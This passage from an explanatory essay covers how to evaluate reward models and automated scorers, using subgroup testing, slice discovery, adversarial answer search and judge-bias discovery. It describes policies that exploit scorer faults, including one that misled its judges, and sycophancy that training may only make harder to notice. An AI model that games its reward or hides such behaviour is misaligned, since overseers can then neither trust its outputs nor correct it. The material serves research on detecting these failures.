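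Two later OpenAI cards, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and the August update card *GPT-5.6* (2026), give results for emotional reliance but have no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy without publishing the results. Testing for emotional reliance is not an adequate substitute, because a model can praise a terrible business plan without encouraging the user to depend on the model.

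In simulated conversations designed to provoke failures, GPT-5.5 Instant broke the emotional-reliance policy in 3.7% of its messages, compared with 0.5% for its predecessor. OpenAI reports this difference was not statistically significant, so the test could not reliably detect even a large relative increase. The August card reports a statistically significant decline in compliance with the self-harm policy, from 96.7% of messages to 90.1%, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses during its online tests. The failures may be rare in ordinary use, or the online tests may have been too insensitive to detect them. OpenAI says it will investigate the discrepancy.

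### Subgroups hidden inside a label

A test set can contain an important segment that nobody has labelled. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied this problem in models that read X-rays. In their most systematic method, an expert listed the subgroups within each diagnosis and labelled the test cases accordingly.

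One model detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist had classed as subtle. It therefore missed about 12 fractures, about 4 of them subtle. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the cases but roughly a third of the misses.

Segmented testing depends on an expert who knows which subgroups matter and has time to label them. Failures in a subgroup the expert didn't list stay hidden, and the list can go out of date as new kinds of case appear. The help desk could divide its billing questions into refunds, failed payments and disputed charges, and still overlook customers who were charged after they cancelled.

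### Reading errors and high-scoring outputs

An expert can also start from a model's outputs and look for patterns. In the same study, a radiologist reviewed a model's errors in detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat it. A radiologist then labelled the test images for drains, so the researchers could measure the model's performance separately on images with and without them.

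The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. About 80% of the positive cases had a drain, so the overall figure mostly described patients already being treated. The model was most likely to miss untreated patients, who are in more danger.

The hidden subgroup also helps explain a difference between two planned segments. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that a pneumothorax model performed differently on men and women, but the difference was no longer significant when the same share of each group had drains. To avoid this confusion, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests each demographic group on the same mix of findings and labels.

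When developers use a scorer to train a policy or select its outputs, an expert should read the highest-scoring outputs. Suppose a trick appears in 0.5% of all outputs but in 5% of the thousand highest-scoring ones. A reader has a 22% chance of seeing it in 50 random outputs, and a 92% chance in 50 drawn at random from the top thousand. But recognising a pattern may take several examples, and the chance of seeing at least three in the second sample is only 46%.

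The method needs readers who can tell when an attractive answer is bad, and it works better if they don't know the scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues read the policy's outputs and discovered that it had misled its judges. Reading only high-scoring outputs will not reveal good answers that the scorer underrates, so the evaluator should also read some known errors of both kinds, bad answers scored too high and good answers scored too low.

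### Clustering a scorer's errors

Slice discovery is an automated search for groups of similar cases on which a model does badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) does this in three steps. It first converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. It then uses a statistical model to group inputs by their embeddings, correct labels and the tested model's predictions. Finally, it describes each group with a phrase whose embedding is close to the group's, which is possible because text is embedded in the same way as images and other inputs.

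Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they already knew of a weak slice. It identified the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. An evaluator who finds no weak slice with such a tool therefore has little reason to conclude that none exists.

Slice discovery needs a held-out sample, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out, and an embedding that separates the cases that matter. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered X-ray cases by a network's internal features. In one dataset, 17% of the pneumothorax cases in the high-error cluster had chest drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. In another, the clusters contained nearly the same proportions of the subgroups the researchers were looking for.

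*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that training encourages a network to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to its task, so its own embedding may not show the differences that cause its errors. If the help desk's scorer ignores whether a link works, its embedding may place working and broken links together. The company could use another model's embedding instead. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) offers another option: group test cases that the training data influenced in similar ways, so that errors in a group are more likely to have the same cause.

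A cluster can look convincing and still be misleading. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 students sets of photos, including many in which a model had failed to detect an object. The students described the kind of photo they thought the model did badly on. The researchers then tested the model on new photos matching each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points below average.

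| How the photos were chosen | Photos matching the description, of 20 | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot, a slice discovery method | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Only 51% of the 136 checkable descriptions were correct, and only Domino did significantly better than random errors. The two discovery methods produced sets that were equally easy to match to a description, but their success rates differed. The number of photos that matched a description was also not significantly related to whether that description was correct.

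Johnson and colleagues suspect that slice discovery algorithms select the errors within a group and leave out many of its correct cases. Suppose the help desk's scorer is wrong on 20% of refund questions, the same rate as on everything else, so it makes 40 errors on 200 refund questions. An algorithm might return 18 of those errors and only two correct cases, which makes the error rate on refunds appear to be 90%. The evaluator therefore needs to measure accuracy on all the refund questions or a random sample of them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) similarly treats slice discovery as a way to generate hypotheses, which evaluators then test on complete slices.

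One can also search the test data for misleading cues before testing any scorer. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones, without starting from a list of expected biases. It found length and formatting cues in the focus domain and apologetic refusals in the safety domain. A scorer could rely on these cues, but their presence doesn't prove that any scorer does. Some are also legitimate, since a refusal is the right answer to certain requests.

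### Searching for answers that the scorer misjudges

Clustering can reveal only the faults that appear in existing outputs. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, generate new answers that a reward model is likely to misjudge. To find good answers with low scores, they start with a policy that usually writes good answers. At each step, the policy proposes its most likely next tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the search chooses the token $y_i$ that minimises

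$$r(x, y_{\le i}) - \alpha \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far and $y_{\le i}$ is the answer with the new token added. The first term favours low scores, and the second favours likely tokens so that the text stays fluent. The paper prints a plus sign between the terms, which would favour unlikely tokens. To find bad answers with high scores, Pathmanathan and Huang use a policy trained on reversed preferences and maximise the score instead.

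After retraining with examples made from 5% of its training pairs, the reward model was on average more robust to changes such as padding, repetition and spelling mistakes, though not to capital letters. Its accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these falls amount to only 3 and 9 pairs.

The method was better than random changes or prompts based on known attributes at finding good answers with low scores. It had no clear advantage in finding bad answers with high scores, where the simpler methods also worked. This limits its value for detecting over-optimisation, because bad answers with high scores are the ones a policy can exploit.

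The search needs scores for unfinished answers, which are only a rough guide because the reward model learned from complete ones. It also needs a policy that reliably writes good or bad answers. Somebody should check that the results are as intended. Pathmanathan and Huang used language models to assess this but did not have people relabel the examples before retraining. They also acknowledge that the method finds failures without explaining them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) addresses this by generating explanations for a reward model's preferences, from which it derives six possible ways to exploit the model.

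*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for unknown biases in language-model judges. A second model rewrites wrong answers to include features that might appeal to the judge, while trying to keep the answers wrong. When the judge chooses one of these answers, it explains its choice, and the second model looks for new biases in the explanation. The researchers add each suspected bias to wrong answers in a separate test set and keep it if the judge's error rate rises.

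One study found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges, and adding these biases raised the average error rate by 6.9 points. The number of biases is less reliable than it appears, because any rise in the error rate counted as a bias. A rewrite with no real effect would pass this test about half the time by chance, so a developer should retest the biases on fresh items.

### Whether a list of segments can ever be complete

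A sceptic could argue that all these methods leave the main problem unsolved. Each segment tests a property that somebody has identified, but a policy can write an enormous variety of answers. Optimisation pushes the policy towards answers that the scorer overrates, so after developers fix the faults they know about, the policy may exploit one they have not found.

The evidence supports much of this argument. Pathmanathan and Huang accept that it may be impossible to generate every kind of failure. *One Bias After Another* found sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models, despite earlier work on both problems. It also found less familiar biases, such as a preference for particular models' styles. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the GPT-5 card, adds that training against a specific behaviour may only make it harder to notice, though it says subtler sycophancy would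 still be a large improvement in the short term.

Random audits of current outputs partly address this problem, because auditors can recognise faults that nobody predicted. Developers can then build a segment for each fault they find, which makes it less likely to return unnoticed. Suppose a scorer has 20 exploitable faults, and a training run has an independent 20% chance of exploiting each one. The chance that it exploits at least one is 99%. Fixing 15 of the faults reduces this to 67%, and fixing 19 reduces it to 20%.

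This calculation is too optimistic if a policy that cannot use one trick learns another. In the worst case, it will keep exploiting faults until developers have fixed them all. But fixing the easiest faults may still help, because the policy may need more training to find the rest, which gives developers more time to stop training while quality is still improving.

Audits cannot guarantee safety either. If a fault appears in one reply in a thousand, auditors must check about 3,000 random replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. On a service with 500 million weekly users, a fault that affects one user in a thousand reaches 500,000 people a week. More audits don't help if the auditors apply the wrong standard, as the approval ratings for the GPT-4o update showed.

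No list of segments can establish that a scorer is safe to optimise against. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly states that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. Segments are still useful because known faults are the easiest to prevent, but their limits are a reason to combine them with audits and a gradual release that can be reversed. If developers also use a new segment for training, as OpenAI did with its sycophancy score, they need a separate test with different examples and judges to find out whether the behaviour has stopped or only become harder to detect.
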